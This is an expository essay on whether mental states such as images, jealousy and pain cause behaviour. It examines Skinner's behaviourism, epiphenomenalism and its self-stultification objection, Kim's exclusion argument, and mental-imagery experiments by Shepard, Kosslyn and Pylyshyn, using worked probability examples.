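Comparing Othello's jealousy to the pain of a stab wound shows what Skinner meant and what evidence he would have needed. Doctors know how a stab wound kills, and they know that an anaesthetic would take away the pain but leave the patient to bleed to death. Nobody has shown anything like this for jealousy. Iago also works on Othello by getting him to believe that Desdemona is unfaithful, and the same hints would hardly have led to murder if Othello had laughed at them. Skinner could reply that a man who laughs has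 a different history. That may be true, but the different history may lead to a different act precisely because it leaves him without the belief and the jealousy.

The claim about Newton is even harder to accept. A woman who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head may work out 340 and 68 and then say 408. If she slips and gets 58 instead of 68, she says 398. Her answer is wrong by exactly the amount of the silent mistake, which is easy to explain if the silent step helped produce the answer. Someone who denies this has to suppose that her history separately produced a silent error and a spoken one of the same size. Skinner himself accepted elsewhere that a silent intention can affect what a person does next.

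Skinner admitted that it was too late to find enough of the events in Hitler's life to make a convincing case, so he argued from usefulness instead. He said that people who want to prevent genocide must change the environment, because changing men's feelings will not stop them killing each other. He added that a better environment might also reduce the tensions that, in his view, people wrongly blame for wars. But if tensions helped to cause wars, we would also expect both to diminish when the environment improved.

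Blanshard's own evidence was mainly that novelists, historians and moralists have always explained action by motives, and he argued that anyone who disagrees with them all has the burden of proof. Skinner replied that they would also have laughed at physicists who announced that a lump of mud contains enormous energy. That is a fair answer to an appeal to authority, but it would have been stronger if Skinner, like the physicists, could have cited a measurement.

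Blanshard also qualified one of the examples in his list. He wrote that on the behaviourist view St Francis's love had no influence on how he treated people, "if that means a feeling as distinct from physical conditions". A materialist can agree with this and still believe that St Francis was kind because he loved people, since for a materialist the love is one of the physical conditions. A materialist can also accept Blanshard's claim that a world without consciousness would contain nothing of value. Skinner did not answer that claim, but it gives a reason to think that consciousness matters, not that it is non-physical. The list is a problem for Skinner only because he went further than materialism requires and said that the hatred, the ideas and the jealousy had no effect.

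### Skipping the engine

Skinner's answers relied on an argument he had already set out in *Science and Human Behavior*. Suppose something in the environment (E) causes an inner state (I), which in turn causes a piece of behaviour (B). If each step follows a law, then E and B must be lawfully related too. Psychologists who want to predict or control B have to go back to E in any case, so they may as well study directly how B depends on E. Skinner granted that knowing about I could clarify the relation between E and B, but said that such knowledge could not alter it.

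Blanshard replied with the example of a car. Every chug of the engine has earlier causes, which are therefore more remote causes of the car's motion, but the car still needs its engine. Similarly, a psychologist may connect the first event in a causal chain with the third without mentioning the second, but the second still happened.

This is correct, and it weakens Skinner's position more than Blanshard noticed. Skinner's argument begins from a chain in which I causes B. If hatred was such a link, it contributed to Hitler's orders. The argument therefore cannot support Skinner's claims about Hitler, Newton and Othello, in which he described a common cause of I and B.

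The engine example does not prove Blanshard right about feelings, though. A speedometer needle also exists whether or not anyone pays attention to it, but it only rises when the car goes faster and does not help move the car. Blanshard showed that something we can ignore may still be a cause, but he did not show that jealousy is one.

### Causes that a scientist can use

Hayes and Brownstein (1986), in *Mentalism, Behavior-Behavior Relations, and a Behavior-Analytic View of the Purposes of Science*, gave the fullest defence of skipping the inner link. They argued from the aims of behaviour analysis, which are to predict and control behaviour, and did not claim that thoughts are unreal or unconnected with action. They treated a scientific law as a rule for scientists to act on. A scientist is always part of someone else's surroundings, so she can act directly on a rule only if it starts from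 something in those surroundings. For example, she can use the rule "when he feels confident, he plays poker well" to predict how he will play. To make him play better, she still has to find out what makes him confident, which the rule doesn't specify.

Hayes and Brownstein compared this with noticing that good Monopoly players are often good at poker. Hardly anyone would conclude that people play poker well *because* they play Monopoly well. We would look for something that explains both skills and the connection between them. But if we notice that good poker players feel self-confident, many people will think the confidence at least partly explains the skill. Hayes and Brownstein thought the two cases were the same, since feeling confident is also something the player does. They therefore wanted to call thoughts and feelings behaviour, so that nobody would forget to explain them.

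They used "environment" to mean everything outside the behaviour, including some things inside the skin. They also accepted that scientists sometimes can't control what they study, as in astronomy, and asked only that explanations appeal to the *kind* of event that someone could in principle control.

The psychologist Peter Killeen had objected that a scientist who studies one link in a chain does nothing wrong by leaving out the earlier ones, since every explanation has to stop somewhere. Hayes and Brownstein replied with Skinner's remark in *About Behaviorism* that one should go back as far as the point where effective action is possible, and that this point is not in the psyche.

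This is a sensible policy for someone who wants to change behaviour, but it gives "cause" a special meaning. Hayes and Brownstein wrote that the rules people silently give themselves can be part of a causal relation but are not causes in the sense behaviour analysts accept. They said such a rule could be called an "intermediate cause", but thought it safer not to use the term. They also said that scientists with other goals may reasonably proceed differently, and gave the example of someone who explains a car's action by its pistons and spark plugs. So their defence is consistent with Hitler's hatred having contributed to his orders, which Skinner had denied.

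Max Hocutt gave a less friendly verdict, written for the fiftieth anniversary of *About Behaviorism* in 2024. He concluded that Skinner wanted "not understanding, but control", according to an abstract on the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies' *Journals* page.

What people can control also changes. Mr B.'s dentist can use cocaine to take away the pain while drilling exactly as before. The cocaine comes from outside, but it is useful because of what it does inside, and a dentist who knew only that drilling is followed by groaning would have no reason to try it. Overskeid points out that computer programs can now use brain scans to identify some of what people imagine, intend and remember. This gives scientists evidence about inner events before any behaviour follows, though not control over them.

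Epidemiologists have had a similar dispute. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* describes an argument by Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman that researchers should not attribute deaths to obesity, but should speak instead of things one can manipulate, such as how much soda people drink. Dieting and surgery can both make someone thinner but may affect her lifespan differently, so "the effect of losing weight" is vague until one says how she loses it. "The effect of picturing rain" is equally vague, since an experimenter might prompt the image with a description or a photograph. This vagueness is a reason to specify the method, but it doesn't show that body fat is harmless or that the image has no effect.

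Behaviourists could keep their experiments and give up the claim that mental explanations are empty or illegitimate. *Neo-Skinnerian Psychology* recommends this, and finds the basis for such a research programme in Skinner's writings from 1938 to 1950. The programme would be compatible with both cognitive psychology and everyday psychology.

### The umbrella in numbers

The woman with the umbrella can show how much a psychologist loses by skipping the inner link. Let E be a grey sky, I her picturing rain and B her taking the umbrella. Suppose she pictures rain on 80% of grey mornings and 10% of clear ones. If she pictures it, she takes the umbrella with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.2. Suppose too that the sky affects her taking the umbrella only through the image. Then:

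p(B, given E) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76

p(B, given not E) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27

A psychologist who recorded only the weather and whether the woman took her umbrella would find that she took it on 76% of grey mornings and 27% of clear ones. That finding would be useful and, as Skinner promised, would make no reference to mental images.

However, the same two figures can arise even if the image does nothing. Suppose that the grey sky makes her picture rain just as often as before and, by a separate route, makes her take the umbrella with probability 0.76, against 0.27 under a clear sky. This is the common cause that Skinner had in mind for Othello. An epiphenomenalist would prefer a third possibility, in which the sky produces a brain event on 80% of grey mornings and 10% of clear ones. The brain event always produces the image, and it makes her take the umbrella with probability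 0.9. Without the brain event there is no image, and she takes the umbrella with probability 0.2.

The chance that she takes the umbrella under each arrangement is as follows:

| | The image causes the action | The sky causes each separately | A brain event causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear morning | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Grey morning | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Grey morning, she pictures rain | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
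| Grey morning, she does not | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| Grey morning, an experimenter produces the image | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Grey morning, an experimenter prevents the image | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The first two rows are the same whichever arrangement is correct, so data about the weather and the umbrella can't show that the image is a byproduct. Skinner's experiments related environments to behaviour, so they gave him this kind of data. To exclude his version of the common cause, someone has to find out when she pictured rain and compare the grey mornings when she did with those when she didn't. Even that doesn't distinguish the first arrangement from the third. To do that, an experimenter has to change the image without changing the brain event that normally produces it. If the image is the brain event, as a materialist may say, nobody can do this, but then there is also no rival cause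 to exclude.

Skinner's shortcut would lose no accuracy if a grey sky always made her picture rain and picturing rain always made her take the umbrella, because anyone who knew about the sky would learn nothing more from the image. In this example, neither link always holds. Someone who predicts on every grey morning that she will take the umbrella is right 76% of the time, but someone who also knows whether she pictured rain, and predicts accordingly, is right 88% of the time.

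If the image is a cause, control also improves. An experimenter who could change only the sky would be able to shift the probability of her behaviour between 27% and 76%, while one who could produce or prevent the image could shift it between 20% and 90%.

Skinner might reply that a full record of her past would do as well as the image, since her past is what makes her picture rain on one grey morning and not on another. That may be true in principle, but nobody has that record, and Skinner couldn't assemble one for Hitler. Asking her what she pictured takes a few seconds, and her answer may be the best available trace of that history, provided her report is grounded.

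### Two causes and two effects

Skinner's argument concerned a chain with one cause at the start and one piece of behaviour at the end. In *Black box inference* (1998), Sober proposed a way to test models that insert an inner variable between causes and effects against models that don't, and applied it to an experiment on conditioning and another on chimpanzees. He returned to Skinner's argument in *Methodological Behaviorism, Causal Chains, and Causal Forks* (2017), where he considered behaviour with more than one environmental cause. He argued that if two environmental causes both act through the same inner state, supposing that the state exists affects what one should predict about environment and behaviour.

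The umbrella can illustrate how. Suppose that a forecast on the radio can also make her picture rain. And suppose that when she pictures rain she sometimes brings in the washing as well, with probability 0.7, against 0.1 when she doesn't. A psychologist who can't observe the image records the following:

- On clear mornings without a forecast, she takes the umbrella 27% of the time and brings in the washing 16% of the time.
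- On grey mornings without a forecast, the figures are 76% and 58%.
- On clear mornings with a forecast of rain, she takes the umbrella 55% of the time. Nobody has yet recorded what she does about the washing.

If the sky and the forecast each affect her behaviour by separate routes, the psychologist has no reason to expect any particular figure for the washing. If both work through a single state that is either present or absent, she can calculate it. Both behaviours then depend on how often the state occurs, so their figures must rise by the same fraction of their ranges. The forecast has raised the umbrella figure four-sevenths of the way from 27% to 76%, so it must raise the washing figure four-sevenths of the way from 16% to 58%, which is 40%. She can make this prediction without observing the state, and test it by watching the washing line.

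Skinner was right that information about the inner link can't alter the relation between environment and behaviour, which is whatever it is. But it can tell a scientist what the relation will be in a case she has not yet studied. (The second behaviour is important here. With the umbrella alone, and no limit on how often each combination of sky and forecast may produce the state, the model could fit any results at all and would predict none of them.)

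The psychologist can also check how often she does both on grey mornings. If the two behaviours depended separately on the sky, she would do both about 44% of the time (0.76 × 0.58). If they share an inner cause, she will do both about 51% of the time. The difference is the kind of surplus Reichenbach found with the two actors, and here it remains after the psychologist has taken the weather into account.

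Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, discusses a version of this test that Sober proposed for chimpanzees. In one experiment, chimpanzees nearly always chose to steal food through an opaque tunnel rather than a clear one. In another, they chose a quiet trapdoor over a noisy one. They might understand that a rival can see and hear them, or they might have learned one habit about tunnels and another about noise. Sober suggested giving both tasks to the same animals, close together in time. If a single understanding of what the rival notices causes both choices, an animal that passes one task should be more likely to pass the other, even with the stimuli held fixed. Two unrelated habits would not produce this correlation.

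Andrews objects that the correlation could appear without any understanding of minds. An animal might have learned that it gets food when nothing *detects* it, and so might treat clear tunnels and noisy doors alike. Detection doesn't require a mind, since even litmus paper detects acid. The test could therefore show that the two choices share an inner cause without showing what kind of cause it is.

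The same difficulty arises with the umbrella and the washing. A surplus on grey mornings would be good evidence that something inside the woman connects the sky with both actions, which is more than Skinner's examples of Hitler and Othello allowed. But it would not show whether that something is the image of rain or a brain event that produces the image as a byproduct.

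## If experiences had no effects, could anyone report them?

An epiphenomenalist can accept everything the psychologist finds out about the woman with the umbrella, and will say that a brain event connects the sky with both her actions. But this view has trouble explaining why she tells the neighbour that she took the umbrella because she pictured rain. Her answer is as physical an act as reaching for the umbrella, so if the image played no part in her reaching, it played no part in her answer either.

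Philosophers call the resulting argument the *self-stultification objection*, because it implies that epiphenomenalists undermine their own claim to know anything about experience. The usual example is pain:

1. A person who says "I am in pain" expresses knowledge only if her pain helped cause her to say it.
2. If epiphenomenalism is true, pains never help cause anything anyone says.
3. So, if it is true, she would say "I am in pain" whether or not she was in pain, and her words do not express knowledge.
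4. The same goes for whatever epiphenomenalists say about experience, including that it exists and that brain events cause it.
5. So if epiphenomenalism is true, nobody can know that it is.

This does not make epiphenomenalism false, since a theory can be true even if no one can know that it is. Most critics therefore add that people obviously do know when they are in pain.

Supposing that the pain causes a belief about the pain doesn't help much if the belief has no physical effects either. She would then know that she was in pain, but her knowledge would not be a cause of her saying so.

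The objection is awkward for one well-known argument that experience is not physical. The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn something new, so Jackson concluded that there is more to know than the physical facts. He was an epiphenomenalist at the time. But if Mary's experience of red has no physical effects, it can't be what makes her say that she has learned something. Nagasawa (2009) calls this the "inconsistency objection" and notes that Jackson thought it the most powerful reply to his argument that he knew of. Jackson later became a physicalist.

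### Reports that share a cause with the pain

William Robinson, who has defended epiphenomenalism for decades, denies that a pain has to cause the knowledge of it. Robinson (2003), in *Epiphenomenalism, Naturally*, suggests that people think it must because they model all knowledge on perception. Strøm-Hansen (2021), in *Epiphenomenalism and Knowledge*, a defence of Robinson, gives the example of someone who says there is a penguin in the bathtub. Unless a penguin has somehow affected her, she is guessing, because she might easily have said it with no penguin there. On the epiphenomenalist view, a report of pain is different, because the brain event that leads to the report also produces the pain.

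Robinson also wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epiphenomenalism, where he makes the point with two diagrams. *Interactionism* is the view that experiences are non-physical and do affect the brain. M is the pain, and P1, P2 and P3 are successive brain events:

Interactionism: P1 → M → P2 → P3 → "I am in pain"

Epiphenomenalism: M ← P1 → P2 → P3 → "I am in pain"

P3 comes late in the sequence and leads to the speech, but the pain does not act directly on it in either diagram. If P3 could carry knowledge of the pain only when the pain acted on it directly, people couldn't know about their pains even if interactionism were true, and hardly anyone believes that. Robinson proposes that P3 instead carries this knowledge because it would not be occurring unless the pain had just occurred. That is true in both diagrams, and nothing in P3 itself indicates whether the pain helped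 cause it. A critic can point out that the pain is at least an indirect cause of P3 in the interactionist diagram. Robinson thinks indirect causation matters only because it ensures that P3 would not occur without the pain, and a common cause ensures this too.

If he is right, there are two ways to understand the claim that she would say "I am in pain" whether or not she was. If a dentist numbed the nerve, the brain event would stop, and so would the pain and the complaint. She would go on complaining without pain only if the brain event continued but no longer produced pain, which would require a change in the laws of nature. Robinson thinks knowledge requires only that the complaint would stop in the ordinary case, such as when the nerve is numbed.

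He seems to be right that something can give us knowledge of an event without being an effect of it. A forecaster can learn from a barometer that a storm is coming, even though a future storm can't have caused the reading. But forecasters trust barometers because they have seen storms follow such readings, and it is less clear how anyone could check reports of pain against the pains.

Robinson's other argument against the perceptual model is weaker. He argues that if knowing about an experience requires a further inner state to represent it, that state should require another to represent it, and so on. Strøm-Hansen, who sides with Robinson, points out that a pain can cause a belief about the pain without anyone knowing about the belief.

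A further reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains how the reports also come to use the right words. A child looks at a tomato while an adult says "red". The tomato causes one brain event and the adult's voice causes another, and the child's brain is sensitive to the pairing. According to epiphenomenalists, the brain event that the tomato causes also produces a sensation of red. After enough training, that brain event leads the child to say "red", so in normal conditions his word matches the kind of sensation that red things give him. This resembles Skinner's account of how a child learns "toothache", except that Skinner allowed the private stimulus to control the word. The encyclopedia's reply explains how words stay matched to sensations if brain events produce sensations in a regular way, but a child with the same training and no sensations would learn to say "red"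 just as well.

### Grains of sand and a stopped clock

Dwayne Moore (not the Moore who defended Skinner) rejects the common-cause reply in *Physical-Effect Epiphenomenalism and Common Underlying Causes* (2012). In another paper that year, he raised three objections to Robinson's version of the reply. Strøm-Hansen sets out these objections and answers them.

In one of them, a twig floating down a stream knocks two grains of sand off a rock. One drifts left and stops against the bank, and the other drifts right and catches on a log a kilometre further on. The twig was a common cause, but what happened to one grain seems irrelevant to what happened to the other. Strøm-Hansen replies that the grains went where they did by accident, whereas epiphenomenalists think a law connects brain events with experiences. Moore had suggested adding such a connection, so that the first grain stops at the bank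 only if the second catches on the log. But then anyone who saw the first grain at the bank could tell where the second one was, which is what Robinson needs.

Moore also used Bertrand Russell's example of a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours ago. Someone who looks at it now gets the right time, but only by luck. Moore thought it equally lucky that the brain event that makes someone say "pain" also produces pain, since under other laws it might have produced an itch or jealousy. But a stopped clock is unreliable because it is wrong for most of the day in the actual world. Moore's reasoning would make a working clock unreliable too, merely because it might have been broken.

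His remaining objection is harder to answer. He asks how anyone knows that the law holds. Michael Pauen made a similar argument in 2006, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls "particularly persuasive". Epiphenomenalists think that the laws connecting brain events with experiences are independent of the laws of physics. A world could therefore have the same physics without those laws, and epiphenomenalists need some reason to think that ours isn't such a world. Even if someone knows for certain what she is feeling now, she needs more than one case to establish a law, so she has to rely on memory. But if last week's toothache had no effects on her brain, it left no trace there, and she would seem to remember it just as clearly if she had felt nothing.

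Alexander Staudacher answered that this is a familiar kind of scepticism. Nobody can prove that they aren't a brain in a vat, but physicists study physical objects without that proof. He thought interactionists would face similar doubts. The Stanford entry adds a doubt for physicalists, in which experiences might be brain states combined with phases of the moon, while memories depend on the brain states alone.

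The comparison with tables is only partly fair. People who believe in tables think that tables help cause them to see tables, so tables are part of their explanation of the evidence. But an epiphenomenalist who explains why she remembers a toothache will mention only brain events, and Pauen simply accepts her explanation. The moon example doesn't help her much either. A physicalist can reject the lunar theory as needlessly complicated, but an epiphenomenalist who does the same has to explain why she doesn't leave out experiences, since that would be simpler still and would account for the same reports and memories.

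In *Self-Stultification Objection*, De Brigard (2014) describes many of Robinson's arguments as attempts to shift the burden of proof by showing that epiphenomenalism is no more stultifying than its rivals. De Brigard tries to shift it back with two counterarguments to one of Robinson's objections. Even if Robinson succeeds, he will have shown only that rival theories share the problem, and epiphenomenalists will still have no evidence for their laws.

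### Knowing a pain by having it

The best answer to Pauen is that people's evidence for their experiences is the experiences themselves, not anything they say or remember. David Chalmers defended this view in 1996, arguing that people are directly *acquainted* with their experiences and that acquaintance is not a causal relation.

The argument he was answering uses a *zombie*, a physical duplicate of a person, but without experiences. Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, gives a version in which she and her zombie twin both scratch a leg and say "Itchiness feels like this". Their brains do the same things, so they seem to form the same belief in the same way. The twin's belief is false and unjustified, so if the same process produced both beliefs, Yetter-Chappell's is unjustified too.

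Chalmers replied that the twins do not have the same belief. When someone thinks "itchiness feels like *this*", the itch is part of the thought. Yetter-Chappell compares this to wondering what a song is called and humming the tune to think about it. The twin has no itch to use in this way. If the itch is part of the belief, it doesn't also have to cause the belief.

Robert Kirk objected that this takes for granted that people are acquainted with their experiences. He imagined that the brain processes that produce experiences also produce minute electrical currents, which have the same structure as the experiences but affect nothing. Nobody would be acquainted with the currents, and Kirk saw no more reason why anyone should be acquainted with experiences if they also affect nothing. Yetter-Chappell answers that Kirk thinks of a person as a physical system with experiences attached, whereas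 a dualist should think that a person consists, at least partly, of her experiences. The itch is then part of her, unlike the currents, which her brain merely gives off.

This view is consistent, but it does little to support reports as evidence. Chalmers wrote that what matters is whether *he* is justified, not whether his brain is. However, the brain produces the reports. If both twins complain of an itch, a doctor hears the same sentence from each, produced by the same kind of process. Acquaintance may let the patient know about her own itch, but the doctor has to rely on Robinson's laws.

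### What each side gives up

Baysan argues in *Rejecting Epiphobia* that philosophers fear epiphenomenalism too much because they treat it as a single view. An epiphenomenalist can deny effects to all mental states or only some, deny all effects or only physical ones, and hold that the states cause nothing at all or only that they cause nothing *in virtue of being mental*. These choices give eight views, and Baysan thinks the argument from self-knowledge threatens only the most extreme, on which nothing mental has any effect of any kind.

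In Baysan's example, Hilda burns her hand on a stove and then decides to run cold water over it. Perhaps her experience of pain causes this decision but its painfulness contributes nothing, just as a red brick breaks a window because it is heavy and not because it is red. Hilda could then know about the experience even if knowledge requires a cause. However, someone in the next room who hears the glass break can work out that something heavy hit the window, but not that the object was red. Similarly, this account could explain how Hilda knows that she had the experience, but not how she knows what her hand feels like, which is what she reports. Baysan also suggests that knowledge of painfulness may be partly made up of painfulness itself, but this is the same as Chalmers's reply.

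Epiphenomenalists have to give up the claim that a pain must help cause a person's knowledge of it. Robinson replaces this requirement with a reliable link between the pain and the knowledge, and Chalmers replaces it with acquaintance with the pain. Anyone who keeps the claim and thinks that people do know about their pains has to hold that pains affect what people say. An interactionist who holds this must deny that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. A physicalist can accept that every physical event has such a cause, but must deny that the pain is anything more than brain activity.

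The objection shows that epiphenomenalists can't use people's reports of their experiences to support epiphenomenalism in the way scientists usually use evidence to support a theory. Epiphenomenalism may still be coherent, because giving up the causal requirement is not absurd.

### Why burning hurts

A simple evolutionary argument against epiphenomenalism is that natural selection could not have favoured consciousness unless it had effects. Epiphenomenalists can easily reply that selection favoured certain brain events because of how they affect behaviour, and that experiences came with them.

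William James had a better argument. Eating when hungry is usually pleasant, and getting burned is usually horrible. If pleasure and pain had no effects, creatures would behave the same way even if food were agony and burns were delightful, so natural selection could not have matched pleasure with what helps them and pain with what harms them. The epiphenomenalist would have to accept the match as a remarkable coincidence.

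The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers by separating two systems in the brain. Sensory events give the animal information about what is happening, while reward events make it repeat what it has just done. Both affect behaviour, so natural selection can coordinate them. An animal whose reward system responded to burns, for example, would not survive long. On this account, "pleasure" names whatever reward events produce in consciousness.

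That makes it true by definition that reward events produce pleasure, but James could still ask why the experience they produce feels good. If they produced what people now feel when they are burned, that experience would still feel bad even if it were called "pleasure".

But James's argument also needs an assumption about pain. Interactionists think that pain makes animals avoid things. If it attracted them instead, selection would have favoured animals that found food agonising, and feelings would not match what is useful. So interactionists have to assume that pain tends by its nature to repel, or else accept a coincidence too. The assumption is plausible, since it is hard to imagine agony that nobody was inclined to escape. If it is true, James's argument is good evidence against the view that pains have no effects.

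### Thinking one's way to a conclusion

Three years after his debate with Skinner, Blanshard (1970), in *The Limits of Naturalism*, argued that epiphenomenalists cannot explain reasoning. They hold that each brain event causes the next and also produces a thought, which affects nothing, not even the next thought. In Blanshard's example, someone thinks that either a group or Oswald killed President Kennedy, and that no group was involved. She concludes that it was Oswald. Blanshard says this thought comes to her, rather than one about cherry trees in May, because the premises she had in mind entail it. If so, the content of one thought helps explain the next, which epiphenomenalists deny.

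He went further and claimed that the entailment itself, which is timeless, helps to bring about the conclusion. This is hard to accept, because people often draw conclusions that don't follow, and no entailment can explain those. Whatever leads people to invalid conclusions might also lead them to valid ones.

Blanshard also thought that anyone who defends epiphenomenalism contradicts it. She assumes that she accepts the theory because of the evidence and that her intention to persuade affects what she says. If her brain produces her conclusions without regard to evidence, he wrote, it is "a piece of pure luck" when they are sensible.

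A physical process can follow the rules of logic without relying on luck. A pocket calculator shows 408 when someone multiplies 17 by 24 because its makers designed its circuits to follow the rules of arithmetic. Evolution and schooling might shape a brain in a similar way. An epiphenomenalist can therefore explain why people reach sensible conclusions, but she still has to say that their conscious grasp of the premises contributed nothing.

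Robinson avoids even this by treating beliefs differently from pains. He thinks it quite plausible that a belief consists in how someone's neurons are connected, and that drawing a conclusion from it is a sequence of brain activity. Beliefs in this sense physically cause people to act. But he denies that a sentence has to copy an earlier inner thought with the same content. If speech needed an inner thought behind it to make sense, that thought would presumably need another behind it. So a woman who says "I think it's going to rain" may be right about what she thinks without having copied it from an inner thought. Robinson says her words express her thoughts if they fit coherently with the rest of what she says and does.

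### The same worry for physicalists

Self-stultification is no problem for a physicalist who thinks that being in pain just is being in a certain kind of brain state, because brain states can cause speech. But many physicalists doubt that each mental property is identical with a single physical property, because two people can both believe that it will rain although their brains differ in detail. Philosophers say that different brain states *realise* the same belief. The belief is then not identical with any one of these states, and Jaegwon Kim argued that it would therefore have no effects.

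Baysan presents Kim's *exclusion argument* as five claims that cannot all be true. Applied to Hilda at the tap, they are:

- Her pain is enough to cause her to move her hand under the water.
- The movement also has a sufficient physical cause at the same time.
- The pain is not identical with that physical cause.
- If an event has two sufficient causes at once, it is *overdetermined*, like the death of a man whom two marksmen shoot at the same moment.
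- Mental causes do not routinely overdetermine behaviour.

Kim concluded that mental properties must be physical properties to cause anything. Physicalists who disagree usually reject the claim about overdetermination. If one marksman had not fired, the other would still have killed the man. But if physicalism is true, Hilda could not have been in that brain state without the pain, so the two are not independent causes in the way the marksmen are. Critics object that this difference does not explain how the pain causes anything. Sydney Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson have developed one explanation, in which the pain's causal powers are some of the brain state's causal powers. When Hilda moves her hand, a single power that belongs to both the pain and the brain state causes the movement.

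Kim asked what a pain causes beyond what the brain state that realises it already causes. Shapiro and Sober objected to the question. An experimenter can change a mouse's tail without changing its genes, but nobody can remove a pain and leave in place the brain state that realises it. Nothing could therefore count as a separate contribution from the pain, so the lack of one doesn't show that the pain has no effects.

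This answers Kim's demand well, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that removing a reason to think mental properties have no effects does not give a reason to think they have some. Baltimore argued that there are other reasons to think they have none. Michael Baumgartner objected that Shapiro and Sober explain causation in terms of what happens when someone intervenes, and that this account cannot make sense of claims about mental properties.

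Physicalists are still better placed than dualist epiphenomenalists to explain reports. If the brain state realises the pain, the brain state cannot occur without the pain. Physicalists therefore don't need an extra law of nature to connect the two, so Pauen's question about how anyone could know such a law does not arise.

### From knowing a pain to knowing a cause

The objection doesn't apply to Skinner's account of toothache for a similar reason, since he took the ache to be physical and able to control what a child says. He could hold that anger was a collateral product of whatever made a man snap at his friend, and also that the anger caused the man to say "I felt angry" a minute later. If Blanshard was right that a description of the body leaves out how anger feels, the same problem arises for that feeling. But this is an objection to Skinner's materialism, and it would apply equally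 to a materialist who thought that anger causes nearly everything people do.

The objection also gives no reason to trust people's explanations of their behaviour. Suppose it is right that nobody can know about a mental image unless the image helps to produce the knowledge. If the woman with the umbrella knows that she pictured rain, her image had at least one effect, and her report of it may well be grounded. But the report could still be unfaithful about why she took the umbrella.

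## Do mental images and felt intentions do any work?

Even if the woman with the umbrella knows that she pictured rain, only experiments can show whether images like hers affect what people do. The experiments need a task in which using an image has a measurable effect on behaviour. Psychologists found such tasks in the 1970s by measuring how long people took to answer.

### Turning blocks and crossing maps

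In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. The participants pulled one lever if both drawings showed the same shape and another if they didn't. In half the pairs, the shapes were the same, but one was turned by 0 to 180 degrees. In the rest, one shape was a mirror image of the other, so nobody could tell them apart by spotting a feature that only one had.

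Participants took about one second when matching shapes pointed the same way, and four to six seconds when one was turned by 180 degrees. In between, the times rose in a straight line. The average rate was roughly 60 degrees per second, so the time needed was approximately:

1 second + (angle ÷ 60) seconds

A pair that differed by 120 degrees therefore took about three seconds. Turning a shape in depth took no longer than turning it flat on the page, although a turn in depth changes the drawing in a much more complicated way. All the participants said they had imagined turning one object until it lined up with the other, and that they could do this only at a limited speed. Shepard and Metzler warned that such reports need caution, but here the reports and the response times agreed.

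Stephen Kosslyn looked for a similar effect when people search a mental image. In his first attempt, people who moved their attention across an imagined speedboat from the motor to the anchor covered more distance than those who stopped at the porthole, but they also passed more parts of the boat, so they might just have been working through a list. *Visual Images Preserve Metric Spatial Information* (Kosslyn, Reiser and Ball, 1978) therefore separated distance from the number of things passed. In one experiment, people searched imagined rows of letters, and both greater distance and more letters in between added to the search time.

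In another experiment, eleven students learned a map of a fictional island until they could draw the positions of seven objects to within 0.64 cm. They then pictured the map, focused on one object and heard the name of another. They imagined a black speck flying straight to the second object and pressed a button when it arrived. Their average times rose with distance, with a correlation of 0.97. A separate group learned the same map and also began by focusing on one object, but only had to decide as fast as possible whether the second object was on the map. They answered more quickly, and their times barely correlated with distance (0.09).

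Kosslyn and colleagues concluded that mental images preserve distances, that people can use them, and that they are not merely epiphenomenal. However, several participants said they had to slow down over the shortest distances because four of the objects were crowded together, and their response times show no sign of this. This suggests less confidence in introspection, since the participants may well have been right that they were scanning an image but wrong about how they did it.

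"Not merely epiphenomenal" can mean several things, though. Thomas (1989), in *Experience and Theory as Determinants of Attitudes toward Mental Representation*, separates three questions: whether people have imagery, whether it helps them think, and whether it involves anything like a picture. Plato seems to have held that images are like pictures but useless for thinking, whereas Thomas thinks they are important but not like pictures.

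The experience of an image also differs from the *representation* underlying it, which is whatever brain state carries the information about how the object looks. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) considered whether the image people experience might merely accompany the processing. The response times show that some internal process takes longer for larger angles and distances. They can't show whether the experience is part of that process or only a byproduct, like the reading on a speedometer.

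### Knowing how seeing would go

The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that even the response times had a simpler explanation. In *Mental imagery* (2002), he describes a box that emits long and short pulses in a regular pattern. An engineer could study the wiring without learning why the pattern occurs, because the pulses are English words in Morse code and the pattern comes from the spelling rule that *i* usually goes before *e*. The same box could produce different patterns if someone used it to send another language.

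Pylyshyn held that imagery experiments are like this. When a psychologist asks people to imagine something, they use what they know about how it would look and simulate as much of it as they can. They may be unable to put this knowledge into words, so he called it *tacit knowledge*. Anyone told to imagine a speck flying across a map knows that longer flights take longer. Someone who imagines a performance of the *Minute Waltz* and finishes far too early has not done what she was asked. We can't learn from the timing in either case how the brain stores maps or music.

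He proposed testing this by changing what people believe about the task. If the results change in a way that fits the new beliefs, they probably come from knowledge rather than from fixed machinery. For example, many people who imagine laying a yellow filter over a blue one "see" the wrong colour because they don't know that the overlap looks green. After a lesson on filters, they should see green.

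Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon applied this test to scanning. They showed people a map with a light at each location, on which turning on one light turned off another. People then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light come on. Distance did not affect their times, either in this task or when they had to focus on one place, move to a second and give the compass direction back to the first.

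These experiments show that people don't have to scan an image to get from one place in it to another. Results from Kosslyn's fast-answering group had already suggested this. But people may do something different when they hop between imagined lights than when they scan, so the experiments don't show that scanning times depend only on what people believe about scanning.

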